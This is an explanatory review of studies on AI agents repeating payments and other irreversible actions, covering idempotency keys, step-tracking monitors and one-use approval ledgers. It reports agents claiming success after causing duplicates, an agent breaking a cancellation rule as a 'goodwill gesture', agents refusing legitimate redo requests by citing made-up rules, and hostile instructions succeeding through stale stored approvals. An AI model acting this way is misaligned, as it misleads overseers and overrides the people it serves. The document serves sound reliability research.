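With a fixed delay, waiting slightly too long adds little time and works nearly perfectly, and a wait of two minutes also reached 99%. It even did better than keys as the agents used them. Waiting is less effective with heavy-tailed delays. Li drew these so that each doubling of the waiting time covers about the same additional share of them, roughly 13%. Going from one minute to two therefore covers about as many additional delays as going from one hour to two. Even software that was given the exact time each delayed request would run, and waited no longer than necessary, took 19.5 minutes per episode on average.

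The percentages depend on the delays Li chose, and real payment services may behave better or worse. But no waiting time covers every request unless delays have an upper limit.

### One key for both attempts

With an idempotency key, the agent doesn't need to know whether an earlier request took effect. Li's second proof assumes that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent keeps sending the request with the same key until it receives an acknowledgement. The first attempt, every retry and any copy made by the transport carry that key, so at most one of them can take effect. The acknowledgement confirms that at least one has, so the request takes effect exactly once.

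In the timeline above, the agent would attach the key "invoice-23" to its requests at 0 and 40 seconds. The bank would pay at 40 seconds and record the key. When the delayed request arrived at 90 seconds, the bank would find the key and return the earlier result, so the total would stay at $480 in both columns.

Li tested idempotency keys by letting every non-idempotent write in LIMBO accept one and describing the option in the tools' documentation, with no other changes. Four models attached keys in 98% of episodes with a fault, and their overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

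| Fault | Keys on some writes | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement lost | 9% | 4% |
| Server error hid a success | 21% | 6% |
| Request still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| Batch half finished | 25% | 0% |
| Request delivered twice | 74% | 7% |

Nearly all of the benefit of a key depends on using the same one for every attempt. In the in-flight episodes, agents retried a request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries produced a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% ended in a duplicate, because adding a key on the retry doesn't help if the first request had none. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both ended in a duplicate. Li suggests that the harness assign one key to each intended action and overwrite any key the model supplies on a retry.

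A model can also retry with the wrong key. Liu and Liu's RetryBench team gave models the valid key after a timeout, explained the service's rules, and sometimes showed an additional, useless key, like one an agent might find in a tool log. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in all 40 trials when it saw no other key. It used the valid key in 39 of 40 trials when the prompt called the useless one an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it retried with the useless key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

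### Choosing keys and honouring them

A key must identify the intended job. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends a stable identifier for each piece of work and a new key for new work. The invoice number works well for a payment. A key made from the supplier and the amount would treat two separate $480 payments to the same supplier as one. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a block of time, so a retry just after the block ends would get a different key. When one agent hands part of a job to another, AWS advises passing on the original key or one derived from it by a fixed rule.

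Comparing the contents of requests can catch duplicates when ordinary software does the retrying. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes an incident on 1 May 2026 in which an agent service accepted a request and started work, but a proxy server in front of it returned an error to the sender. Eight seconds later, the sender repeated the request byte for byte. The engineers fixed the problem by storing each request for 30 seconds and returning the first answer to any exact repeat. However, a language model might reword an email on its second attempt, and an exact comparison would miss that duplicate. The 30-second window would also miss a repeat that arrives an hour later.

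The service can also break the assumption in Li's proof by mishandling keys in several ways. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* explains that the service must claim the key before it acts, in a single step at which only one request can succeed. Otherwise, if two copies of a payment request both check for a stored result before either has saved one, both go ahead. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) models a service that compares new requests only with completed ones. A retry arrives while the original is pending and completes first. The original then completes without the service checking the key again, so the service acts twice on the same key.

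An error after the operation has succeeded can cause the same damage. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) studies software that records decisions about agents' tool calls. In one run, the database saved a record just before it crashed, and the software replied that the service was unavailable. The researchers found from the code that any such error released the idempotency key, so a retry would have created a second record. Saving the key and the record in the same database transaction would prevent this. Services also eventually delete old keys, after which reusing a key no longer makes a retry safe.

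### Better models or better tools

This problem may shrink as models improve. Frontier models almost never duplicated writes whose acknowledgements were lost, while GPT-4.1 often did. The results for in-flight requests also give some support, since GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol 65%. In one episode, Astra carried on with its task without retrying a timed-out LinkedIn post, then consulted the operator when the post did not appear. A stronger model can detect that it lacks the information to act, but someone else then has to supply that information.

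The opposing view is that the tool, or the software that runs it, is responsible for making each action happen exactly once. Li attributes this view to IdempotencyBench, a 2026 project by Sanjana Gopnal Swamy that counts duplicate effects in a hidden ledger and reports results for scripted agents. Shengyao Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) gave five models identical timeouts, some of which hid a completed action. According to Li's summary, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. That result fits either view, because a status query helps only if the model uses it properly.

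In Li's data, each view holds for a different kind of fault. Li estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the tool's contract, meaning what the service accepts and guarantees. For faults that an immediate check can settle, the model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30%. For requests still in flight or delivered twice, the model accounted for 8% and the contract for 81%. Li added this split after planning the study, so it is exploratory, but it matches what the proofs predict.

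The instructions also affect how often agents duplicate actions. When Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, duplicates after faults that a check could resolve rose from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the frontier ones. A model that is careful in one test may also not be careful in another. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to retry in all 128 trials of a single-decision test. It duplicated 65% of in-flight writes in other trials, though the tasks and settings were different.

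The production harnesses made little difference, with duplicate rates of 27% to 30% compared with 26% for the minimal one. But when a harness retried requests automatically, as many software libraries do by default, the share of faulty episodes completed without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%, because the software resent the request before the model saw any error.

Safety software can also lead a careful model to take fewer precautions. Li built a guard that attached keys where possible, checked before retries and told the model it would do so. The guard raised MAI-Code 1.1 Flash's success rate from 59% to 76%. With GPT-6 Sol, however, the duplication rate for in-flight requests rose from 50% to 71%. The model asked the operator for help less often and relied on the guard's check, which couldn't detect in-flight requests either.

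Something similar happened with the services' own lists. Frontier models duplicated 13% of writes when the service had no list to check, compared with 28% when the list was current and 31% when it lagged. Without a list, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. This is weak evidence for removing lists, because only one platform in LIMBO lacked one and the operator always knew the answer. But it suggests that an empty list makes agents overconfident.

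Client software can't prevent every duplicate payment without help from the service. Even a version that could see every request in flight had a success rate of only 87%, mainly because it couldn't stop the transport from delivering a request twice. When the guard attached a key to every write, the success rate rose to 99%. A payment service that honours keys would therefore help a company's accounts agent more than a better model would, although the model still has to handle services that don't honour them. Keys don't settle whether a retry may reuse the finance manager's approval.

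### Reports of success after a duplicate

The agents rarely reported that anything had gone wrong. In the main experiment, 1,279 episodes produced at least one duplicate, and the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of them. In 80%, it also listed no operation as uncertain, so a manager reading the report would have had no reason to check.

Many of these reports were wrong without being dishonest. When the transport delivers a request twice, the agent sees only a success message, and a delayed request may run after the agent has finished. But an agent that resends a request after a timeout, without a key, has good reason to report the outcome as uncertain, and LIMBO's report form allowed this. Other duplicates were easier to avoid. In one episode, GPT-5.4 mini received a server error after sending an email, immediately sent it again and reported completion. Li found no sign that agents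 took more care when an action was irreversible. Agents repeated emails and comments without checking in 9.6% of cases and reversible writes in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

An agent that avoids paying twice can still misreport whether the payment went through. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested a system that kept a durable ledger and blocked repeated actions. On Windows, the system failed to determine the outcome in all 99 trials when its procedure for working out what happened after a crash was switched off, and resolved all 99 when it was switched on. If an accounts agent's payment for invoice 17 times out, an idempotency key makes it safe to send again, but the agent shouldn't email the supplier until it has the bank's receipt confirming that the money has gone out.

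## Not repeating a step that is already finished

An agent can also repeat an action whose outcome was never in doubt. Suppose the bank has confirmed the payment for invoice 23, and the finance manager then writes, "Please take care of invoice 23." The manager may have forgotten about the payment, or may want a second one because the supplier returned the first. An idempotency key made from the invoice number would block a second payment whether or not the manager wanted it, so the agent has to work out what the message asks for.

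### What a second request can mean

A **re-mention** is a message about a finished step that does not order the agent to repeat it. An **authorised redo** is an explicit order to repeat a finished step. A **cancelled step** is one the user has withdrawn. A **blocked step** has a prerequisite the agent has not yet completed.

The wording alone often doesn't show whether a message is an order or a re-mention. "Sort out the insurance certificate" is an order if the agent has not obtained the certificate. Once it has, the same sentence is a re-mention, provided that obtaining the certificate is a once-only step. For a repeatable job such as sending a weekly report, the same request a week later is a new order. The agent needs the message, the trace and the rule to tell these apart.

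| Message after the agent has obtained the certificate | What it is | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Sort out the insurance certificate." | Re-mention | Confirm that it has the certificate and cite the receipt |
| "Can you confirm the certificate is taken care of?" | Re-mention | Confirm that it has the certificate and cite the receipt |
| "The certificate has the wrong address. Get a new one." | Authorised redo | Obtain one new certificate |
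| "The certificate has the wrong address." | Unclear, because it reports a fault but orders nothing | Ask whether to obtain a new one |
| "Get a certificate for the second warehouse too." | New step | Obtain it, if its instructions allow new steps |

If the agent is unsure, it can reply that the step is done and ask whether the user wants it repeated. If the user does, they have to send one more message, whereas an unwanted second payment may be hard to recover.

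### Tools that work once per order

Some tools reject repeated calls. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, includes an online shop with a once-only rule. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) reproduces a version of the shop's policy, which lets the agent call the tools for modifying or exchanging an order's items only once per order. If a customer wants to exchange a lamp and a kettle from the same order, the agent must put both in one call, because it cannot exchange the kettle after it has exchanged the lamp.

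Zhang and colleagues examined the shop transcripts published with τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and found that no model had repeated a once-only operation on the same order. We can infer little about the models from this, because the shop's tools reject such calls.

An agent can lose an option by acting too early. In *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a customer asked to return an office chair, then decided to exchange it instead. An agent running the model LoopTool-8B submitted the return before the customer had confirmed it. This changed the order's status to "return requested", so the tools rejected the exchange. The agent then tried to cancel the return with a tool that did not exist.

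*τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) uses a looser policy that allows one return request and one exchange request per order. The shop adds a note such as "(exchange requested)" to the order's status, so the agent can see which requests have already been made without remembering its earlier calls.

Many services, such as email, offer no such protection.

### A project with traps

Zhang and colleagues tested agents in simulated procurement projects of 5 to 18 steps, such as obtaining an insurance certificate or placing the main equipment order. The opening instructions, called the brief, list the steps and their prerequisites. Under the brief, the agent must perform each step once. If the user mentions a finished step without ordering a redo, the agent must only confirm that it is done.

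The researchers represent a project as a **task-state machine**, G = (V, E, σ, α). V is the set of steps, and E contains the pair (u, v) if step v requires step u. The function σ marks each step as TODO, BLOCKED, DONE or CANCELLED. The set α contains the finished steps that the user has just told the agent to repeat. When the user requests step v, the agent should carry it out exactly once if σ(v) is TODO or v is in α. Otherwise, it should confirm that the step is done if it is finished, decline if it is cancelled, or name the missing prerequisites if it is blocked.

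A step becomes DONE only when there is a receipt. Every request has a new work-order number, and the agent carries out a step by writing a line that combines this number with the step's completion code from the brief. The researchers call this booking the step. Claiming to have finished a step or copying an old booking line does not change the step's status. A program can score every reply by comparing strings, without another model as judge, and it distinguishes six kinds of error.

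| Error | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Re-execution | Repeats a finished step without authorisation |
| Superseded execution | Carries out a cancelled step |
| Premature execution | Carries out a blocked step |
| Omission | Fails to carry out an available step that the user requested |
| Unrequested execution | Carries out a different step from the one requested |
| Refused redo | Refuses to repeat a step after an explicit order |

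Every project lasts 44 turns, however many steps it has. The user requests steps out of order, and a message partway through cancels one step and changes some prerequisites. The trap turns are two requests for blocked steps, two new requests for finished steps, and a status question about the cancelled step. One other request is a genuine redo, so an agent that always refuses to repeat a step will also fail.

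In one project, the agent booked the insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user told it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number, but did not ask it to book the certificate again. To check that such messages were clear, the researchers gave three separate sessions of Claude Fable 5 the once-only rule and had them classify 94 of the messages. The majority classified 90 as re-mentions and none as new orders, and there was no majority on the other four. The researchers spot-checked these classifications, but no human raters classified the messages themselves.

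### Four ways to give the agent the current state

The researchers kept the model, the brief and the projects the same and varied how strongly the current state influenced the agent. With the **transcript** alone, the agent must work out the state from the brief and the conversation. With the **checklist**, software adds an accurate list of every step's status to each user message. With a **directive**, software works out which step the message refers to and adds one line, for example that the step is already DONE and the agent should not redo it. The agent can ignore this line. With **enforcement**, software adds the same line and also rejects any booking of a cancelled, blocked or finished step, except for an authorised redo.

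The checklist comes from the program that generated the project, so it is always right. Directives and enforcement rely on a state machine that the agent's own model builds from the brief, and on a matcher, a separate call to the model that links each message to a step. Either the state machine or the matcher can be wrong.

The table shows strict success, the share of projects in which the agent made none of the six errors. Each figure comes from 128 projects. The 15-step projects have a denser network of prerequisites.

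| Method | Qwen3-235B, 10 steps, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, 10 steps, reasoning | Qwen3-235B, 15 steps, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, 15 steps, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, 10 steps, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 38% | 80% | 50% | 63% | 25% |
| Checklist | 55% | 80% | 59% | 88% | 32% |
| Directive | 84% | 88% | 87% | 95% | 68% |
| Enforcement | 98% | 95% | 98% | 93% | 98% |

Without reasoning, Qwen3-235B handled 91% of individual scored turns correctly when it relied on the transcript, but it got through only 38% of ten-step projects without an error. Longer plans were not clearly harder, with success rates between 34% and 50% for plans of 5 to 18 steps.

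The 98% for enforcement mostly measures the effect of the monitor. A script that booked every request and remembered nothing succeeded in 99% of projects when the same monitor checked its bookings.

Reasoning before each reply narrowed the gaps between methods, mainly by improving the agent's use of the transcript. In ten-step projects, it cut re-executions from 70 to 17 per 128 projects. No method was then significantly better than the next weaker one at that length. In 15-step projects, the checklist still raised success from 63% to 88%. Enforcement was not significantly better than directives at any project size.

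Reasoning also caused some new failures. In five-step projects, the agent did worse with the checklist than with the transcript (68% compared with 77%) and refused 23 genuine requests to redo a step. In other runs, it declined steps it should have carried out and cited rules it had made up, such as a clause terminating the project.

### Reading a new request as a new order

The once-only sentence in the brief makes a large difference. Working from the transcript, DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning completed 16 of 32 projects without the sentence and all 32 with it. Qwen3-235B with reasoning went from 29% to 80% on ten-step projects, although the timing of the traps also changed between those two runs. Without the sentence, the agents read a new request for a finished step as a new order, which Zhang and colleagues call the fresh-order hazard.

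That reading isn't obviously wrong if nobody has told the agent that the step should happen only once, since people do order the same thing twice. Some of these failures therefore come from incomplete instructions. Reasoning can help an agent apply a rule it has been given, but the agent can't reliably infer a rule that the user left out.

Repeats also happened when the brief included the rule. To find out why, the researchers went back to 248 turns where the user made a new request for a finished step and Qwen3-235B had only the transcript. They kept the earlier conversation fixed, changed one thing at a time and sampled eight replies. They did the same at 100 turns in a version of the test where the agent makes real tool calls. The table shows how often the agent repeated the step.

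| Change | Written booking lines | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 9% |
| Accurate checklist in the user's message | 10% | 2% |
| Accurate checklist in the system prompt | 21% | 9% |
| Directive in the user's message | 1% | 0% |
| Directive in the system prompt | 9% | 4% |
| Agent's earlier booking rewritten as ordinary prose | 36% | 8% |
| Agent's earlier reply deleted | 79% | 13% |

When the researchers replayed the unchanged turns with no randomness in the model's output, the agent repeated the step 52 times. In 42 of these replies, it never mentioned that the step was done. It identified the step, confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and made the booking. One reply contained the argument "Step s9 requires s5; s5 is complete; therefore s9 can be performed". The agent had checked whether it could carry out the step, but not whether it still needed to. A DONE mark on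 the checklist helps only if the agent looks up the requested step as well as its prerequisites.

The agent's own booking line was also a better reminder than the same information in other words. Rewriting the line as prose raised the repeat rate for written bookings from 21% to 36%, but made no real difference for bookings made through tool calls.

Other repeats came from the test's format. When the user asked Qwen3-235B to confirm a finished step, the agent booked it again in 91 of 248 cases. In 78 of those replies, it correctly wrote that the step was complete, then added a booking line with the new number as if it were a receipt. Qwen3.6-35B often did this too. It repeated steps on 47% of trap turns when it wrote booking lines, but on 2% when it had to make tool calls.

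The main results therefore probably understate how useful a checklist is. Under a more lenient scoring method, which ignores booking lines inside a refusal, Qwen3-235B without reasoning succeeded on 50% of ten-step projects with the transcript, 79% with the checklist, 90% with directives and 98% with enforcement. With tool calls and strict scoring, the figures were 34%, 62%, 96% and 98%, respectively, but the checklist cut re-executions from 39 to 2 over 50 projects, and most of the remaining errors were blocked or unrequested steps.

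Moving the directives from the user's message to the system prompt also lowered success on ten-step projects, from 84% to 39%. With enforcement, success fell from 98% to 66%, because the monitor could reject wrong bookings but couldn't make the agent carry out the right ones.

### Coding agents and bugs that are already fixed

Newer models make a similar mistake when they get a bug report about a problem someone has already fixed. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 200 such reports. The models should have left the code unchanged, but they edited it in 35% to 65% of cases.

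Telling the agents to reproduce the bug first did not help. Telling them to reproduce it and leave the code alone if there was nothing to fix raised the share of correct decisions from 65% to about 81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from about 61% to 89% for GPT-5.4 mini. But when an earlier fix was incomplete, the same instruction made the agents wrongly leave the code alone more often, with the rate rising from 71% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 77% to 94% for GPT-5.4 mini.

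More reasoning barely helped with these bug reports. GPT-5.4 mini's share of correct decisions rose from 61.5% at low reasoning effort to 65.8% at the highest, which could be chance. In the procurement projects, reasoning helped most when the brief told the agent what to do about finished steps, and most of the bug reports had no comparable instruction.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in coding tasks that an agent could not finish without outside help. In nearly every run, the agent collected enough evidence to show that it needed help, but in a third of them it continued until it had used up its budget.

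### A ledger the agent writes itself

Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B keep its own ledger. They instructed the agent to record each change of status in its replies, and software showed it the ledger at every turn without checking the entries. Without reasoning, the agent succeeded in 70% of ten-step projects and 79% of 15-step projects with its own ledger, compared with 55% and 59% with the accurate checklist.

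The researchers suggest that writing down a status influences the agent's later behavior more than reading one does. This fits the finding that the agent's own booking lines are better reminders than prose. Writing the ledger may also work like a small amount of reasoning, because the agent has to state what has changed before it continues.

However, the ledger did not reduce re-executions. There were 27 and 21 per 128 projects with the ledger, compared with 25 and 19 with the checklist. Nearly all the repeats with the ledger happened when the agent's own entry already marked the step as DONE. Under the more lenient scoring, the ledger's success rates were 81% and 80%, close to the checklist's 79% and 77%, so much of the ledger's lead may come from how the agent worded its refusals. The experiment gives little reason to prefer an unchecked ledger for preventing double payments.

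### Memory that retrieves earlier messages

Many memory systems store past exchanges and retrieve those that seem relevant to the current message. The researchers tested two of them on Qwen3-235B with its reasoning turned off. One retrieved the five most similar exchanges word for word. The other, Mem0, used a language model to extract facts and store them as short statements. Along with the brief, the agent had either the full transcript or only the last two exchanges and the retrieved material.

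| Record available to the agent | Success, 10 steps | Success, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% | 50% |
| Similar exchanges instead of the transcript | 0% | 2% |
| Mem0 instead of the transcript | 0% | 0% |
| Transcript and similar exchanges | 67% | 71% |
| Transcript and Mem0 | 43% | 45% |

When retrieval replaced the transcript, the agent failed almost every project, mostly by omitting steps. Omissions on ten-step projects rose from 35 per 128 projects with the transcript to 157 when the agent retrieved similar exchanges and 299 when it used Mem0. Similarity to the current message is a poor guide to which earlier events determine the project's state. Suppose the user asks for the main equipment order, which requires a signed contract. A search for messages like the request may find earlier discussions of equipment but not the receipt for the contract, so the agent may conclude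 that the order is still blocked.

Adding similar exchanges to the full transcript roughly halved the re-executions. When the agent still repeated a step, the retrieved exchanges never included that step's receipt. Mem0 gave no such benefit, even though its statements often included the right receipt number. In the 15-step projects, they named the finished step and its receipt at 57 of the 71 turns where the agent repeated a step. The agent's own receipt, quoted word for word, again seems to have been a better reminder than a paraphrase.

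### When enforcement has the wrong information

Enforcement reliably prevents repeats if the software can identify which step the user means. This was easy in the main experiment because requests used a fixed set of phrases. The researchers then had another model reword the requests and ran Qwen3-235B without reasoning on 64 projects of 15 steps each.

| Method | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
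| Transcript | 41% | 50% |
| Checklist | 62% | 61% |
| Directive | 92% | 58% |
| Enforcement | 100% | 78% |

The matcher still identified the right step in about 98% of messages. Nearly all of its errors involved one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which it linked to the wrong equipment step. The software then reported that an available step was blocked or already done, and the agent acted on that report. One such error is enough to fail a project. With the transcript alone, the agent interpreted the same phrase correctly.

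A monitor that tracks only each step's status can also allow work that the user did not request. In 32 of 111 cases where a message could refer to either of two available steps, the agent with enforcement booked one when it should have asked which the user meant. In the tool-call version, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes responded to a request for a blocked step by carrying out the prerequisites and then the step itself. The monitor allowed each call because every step was available by the time the agent reached it. A stricter monitor that also refused steps other than the one requested eliminated these errors and raised the share of projects completed from 88% to 96%.

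The researchers also corrupted the software's state by randomly changing DONE marks and deleting prerequisites. Success with enforcement fell from 98% to 72% with about 0.8 corruptions per project, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5. A false DONE mark did the most damage. It caused failure in all 12 projects where it was the only corruption, because the agent never carried out the marked step. Deleting one prerequisite caused no failures in the 16 projects where that was the only corruption. Rebuilding the list of finished steps from stored receipts would have corrected nearly all the wrong decisions, which is a good reason to keep receipts as well as status marks.

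Enforcement can also mislead the user if the monitor rejects a booking after the agent has written a reply that presents the work as complete. This happened with 70 of 86 rejected bookings by Qwen3.6-35B in one set of projects. When the software reported the rejection immediately and let the agent rewrite its reply, none of the 89 replies after a rejection presented the work as complete, and success did not fall.

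### When enforcement helps and when it hurts

Zhang and colleagues used the airline conversations in τ²-bench to test enforcement outside their own projects. The airline's tools do not check some of its rules, including those on cancellation. Qwen3-235B turned the written policy into 16 rules, and a monitor applied them to every call that would change a booking.

The share of successful conversations rose from 39% to 54%. The agent made 26 rule-breaking changes without the monitor and none with it. Most of the blocked calls were ineligible cancellations, wrong compensation amounts or forbidden changes to tickets, so the result is stronger evidence for enforcing policy rules in general than for preventing repeated steps.

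Two weaker methods raised success almost as much as enforcement did. Showing the agent the relevant facts and rules raised it to 52%, with four forbidden changes. Returning a warning that the agent could override by repeating the call raised it to 49%, with eight forbidden changes. In one of these cases, the agent acknowledged that a reservation did not qualify for cancellation but cancelled it anyway as a "goodwill gesture". The differences in success between the three methods could be due to chance, but only enforcement prevented every forbidden change.

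The monitor made no clear difference for Qwen3.6-35B, which succeeded 73% of the time without it and 75.5% with it. Only 3.5% of this agent's conversations contained a rule violation that the monitor could detect, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of Qwen3.6-35B's mistakes were permitted changes with the wrong details, such as the wrong flight.

Enforcement hurt performance on PM-Bench, a simulated week in which an agent must act on earlier instructions when the right cue appears. Finished tasks disappear from the menu, so the agent can't repeat them. The difficult part is deciding from a written scene whether a task is due now. The researchers compared two monitors. One allowed only tasks that the matcher classified as due, and the other blocked only tasks that its record listed as finished or cancelled. The F1 scores combine the share of due tasks that the agent chose with the share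 of its choices that were due. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Ledger written by the agent | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Record shown to the agent | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Monitor using the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Monitor using recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Showing the agent the record worked best for Qwen3-235B and tied with directives for Qwen3.6-35B. It also worked better than the agent's own ledger, whereas the ledger did better in the procurement test. With Qwen3.6-35B, the matcher identified only 37% of the due tasks. The monitor that relied on it blocked about 22 choices per run, including about 17 correct ones.

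## Permission that is good for one use

Suppose the accounts agent has already made its three large payments, so it asks the finance manager to approve $12,000 for invoice 31. The manager approves, the agent sends the payment, and the request times out. An idempotency key makes it safe to resend the same payment, but it doesn't determine what else the approval allows. The agent might use the approval to pay a corrected amount, pass it to another agent, or treat it as permission to pay this supplier from now on.

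### Permissions, tokens and actions

A **one-use permission** lets one particular action take effect once. A **standing permission** allows every matching action until it expires or someone withdraws it. A **one-use token** is a credential that represents a permission and that a service accepts only once. Software can create several tokens for the same permission. A **once-only action** should take effect at most once, however many permissions exist. If two managers each approve invoice 31, the agent has two permissions but should still pay once. A repeatable action, such as sending a weekly report, may still need a new one-use permission each time.

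| What happens next | One-use permission for this exact payment | Standing permission to pay this supplier up to $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier corrects the amount to $12,500 | The agent needs a new approval | The agent may pay |
| The payment times out | The agent may only repeat the same payment, in a way that lets one take effect | The permission doesn't stop a second payment |
| The bank rejects the payment | It depends on whether the permission covers one attempt or one completed payment | The agent may try again |
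| The agent hands the job to another agent | Only one of them may pay | Both may pay, if the permission covers both |
| The approval is a week old and unused | The agent may pay if the approval hasn't expired and the facts behind it still hold | The agent may pay until the permission expires or the manager withdraws it |

To apply a one-use permission, software needs an exact description of what the manager approved. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) builds this description from the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects, so a payment of $12,500 is a different action from one of $12,000. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents, is stricter. In its example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report. Approval for one summary doesn't cover an edited summary, or even an identical one that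 the agent generates again, because the approval applies only to one particular stored value.

Agenra's monitor marks the permission as used before the tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails. This avoids having to work out whether a failed call took effect, but the agent needs a new approval even after a harmless failure. The monitor counts sends separately from approvals. When Shivakumar and colleagues raised the limit on sends from one to two, the agent could send the report twice, but only with a second approval.

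A permission that covers several objects can also be used up on the wrong one. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and someone widens the permission for B to cover either file. If the monitor uses the first permission that fits, and the widened one comes first, deleting A uses it up. The agent can then delete A a second time but can't delete B.

*Trident* (2026), a security design for agents that read untrusted text, lets the user choose between the two kinds of permission. In its example, an agent is allowed to make one payment to a caterer, who then adds a small fee for damage. The user can approve that exact fee payment, and the software will ask again if the agent proposes it a second time. Or the user can confirm a new rule that allows further payments to the caterer until the task ends.

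### How one approval can move the money twice

Xu and colleagues use the term **semantic replay** for when an agent uses one authorisation more often than the user allowed, even though each token works only once. In their example, a user confirms a single transfer of $500. The table compares a system that tracks only tokens with their system, CapLease, which tracks the approval itself.

| Step | Tracking tokens only | CapLease |
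|---|---|---|
| The user confirms the transfer | The issuer creates token z₁ | The ledger creates one record with one slot, marked "issued" |
| The agent requests the transfer | The service accepts z₁ and moves $500 | The ledger marks the slot "prepared" and assigns it key k, and the service moves $500 under k |
| The network loses the acknowledgement | The agent doesn't know the outcome | The slot stays "prepared" |
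| The agent requests the same transfer again | The issuer creates a new token, z₂ | The ledger finds the existing record and creates nothing new |
| The software submits it again | The service accepts z₂ and moves another $500 | The service recognises k and returns the original result, and the ledger marks the slot "committed" |
| Total moved | $1,000 | $500 |

The issuer in the middle column correctly rejects any second use of z₁, but it fails because it has no record that z₁ and z₂ come from the same user decision.

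CapLease defines an authorisation as α = (σ, e, b), where σ is the exact action, e is the user's confirmation and b is the budget, meaning how many times the action may happen. The ledger allows only one record for each pair of σ and e. A larger budget gives the record more slots, and each slot goes through the same three states. For every authorisation, the system should satisfy

N_effect ≤ N_admit ≤ N_issue ≤ b

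N_issue is the number of slots created, N_admit is the number that pass from "issued" to "prepared", and N_effect is the number of times the action takes effect. With tokens alone, the $500 transfer breaks the last inequality because the system issues two permissions when the budget is one.

Each inequality depends on a different mechanism. The single record keeps N_issue within the budget. The ledger changes a slot from "issued" to "prepared" in one indivisible step, so if two workers try to use the same slot at once, only one succeeds. This keeps N_admit within N_issue. The inequality between effects and admissions holds only if the service honours the key. When the researchers ran CapLease with a service that ignored keys, they got duplicate effects.

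The record also has an expiry time, so last week's approval may no longer work. If an agent delegates the transfer, the second agent draws on the same budget. The manager can withdraw an approval while its slot is still "issued", but once the slot is "prepared", the transfer may already be under way.

### How often agents ask again

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents cause this problem by running three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, each with four kinds of uncertain outcome. They ran each combination three times, producing 10,152 trajectories. The agents proposed an equivalent action again in 4,036 trajectories, or 39.8%. The rate was 58% after a lost acknowledgement, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% after a delegation or restart.

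These are repeated proposals, some of which may be justified retries. The rate probably depends on the model and on whether it can check the outcome first, since the frontier models in Li's LIMBO experiment nearly always checked before resending after a lost acknowledgement. But the token-only system issued a new token for every repeated request. In a separate test, three published permission systems, Progent, PACT and AIRGuard, also allowed every such reissue, because they check whether an action is authorised but don't track how many times the agent has used the authorisation.

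CapLease and a simpler design called Server Ledger both prevented all of the repeats. CapLease gives the software that performs the action a signed document listing what the user approved, while Server Ledger keeps this information on the server and hands out only a reference to it. Both use the same records and the same three states, so the protection comes from the durable record, and the signed document adds nothing to it. When the service honoured keys, neither design exceeded its budget, and 12,000 runs in which the researchers killed and restarted processes produced no duplicate effects. This mostly confirms that the software implements its rules correctly, since those rules forbid duplicate effects.

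The guarantee also depends on information that the ledger can't check. If the approval screen records one click as two confirmations, the ledger creates two valid records. The software must also recognise when two calls in different forms request the same action. General matching missed 13.9% of equivalent calls, while rules written for each tool missed 0.9%.

### Approvals that last longer than their reason

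Many coding agents save a user's approval of an action and reuse it later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined the source code of eight production agents to see what these stored approvals cover. Four of the eight save the user's answer as a rule that allows later actions. After an agent had completed 64 harmless tasks, they measured how many future actions went through without the approval they would normally have needed.

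| Agent | What a stored approval matches | Actions newly allowed after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | 100% |
| Gemini CLI | The name of the command | 84% |
| Codex | The opening part of the command | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100% after a single task. If a stored approval matches only the tool's name, a user who approves one harmless command may also have approved every other command the tool can run.

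Old approvals can also remove the last obstacle to an attack. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave six models tasks containing hostile instructions, and simulated approvals that applied to a whole tool. After 64 harmless tasks, the attacks succeeded in up to 35.1% of cases, compared with none when the agent had no stored approvals. This happened because the software stopped prompting for approval, not because the models generally attempted more harmful actions as approvals accumulated. Claude Sonnet 5 almost never attempted the harmful action, so stored approvals made no difference to its results. The test counts any attack that reaches an approval prompt as stopped, which overstates the protection if users approve without reading.

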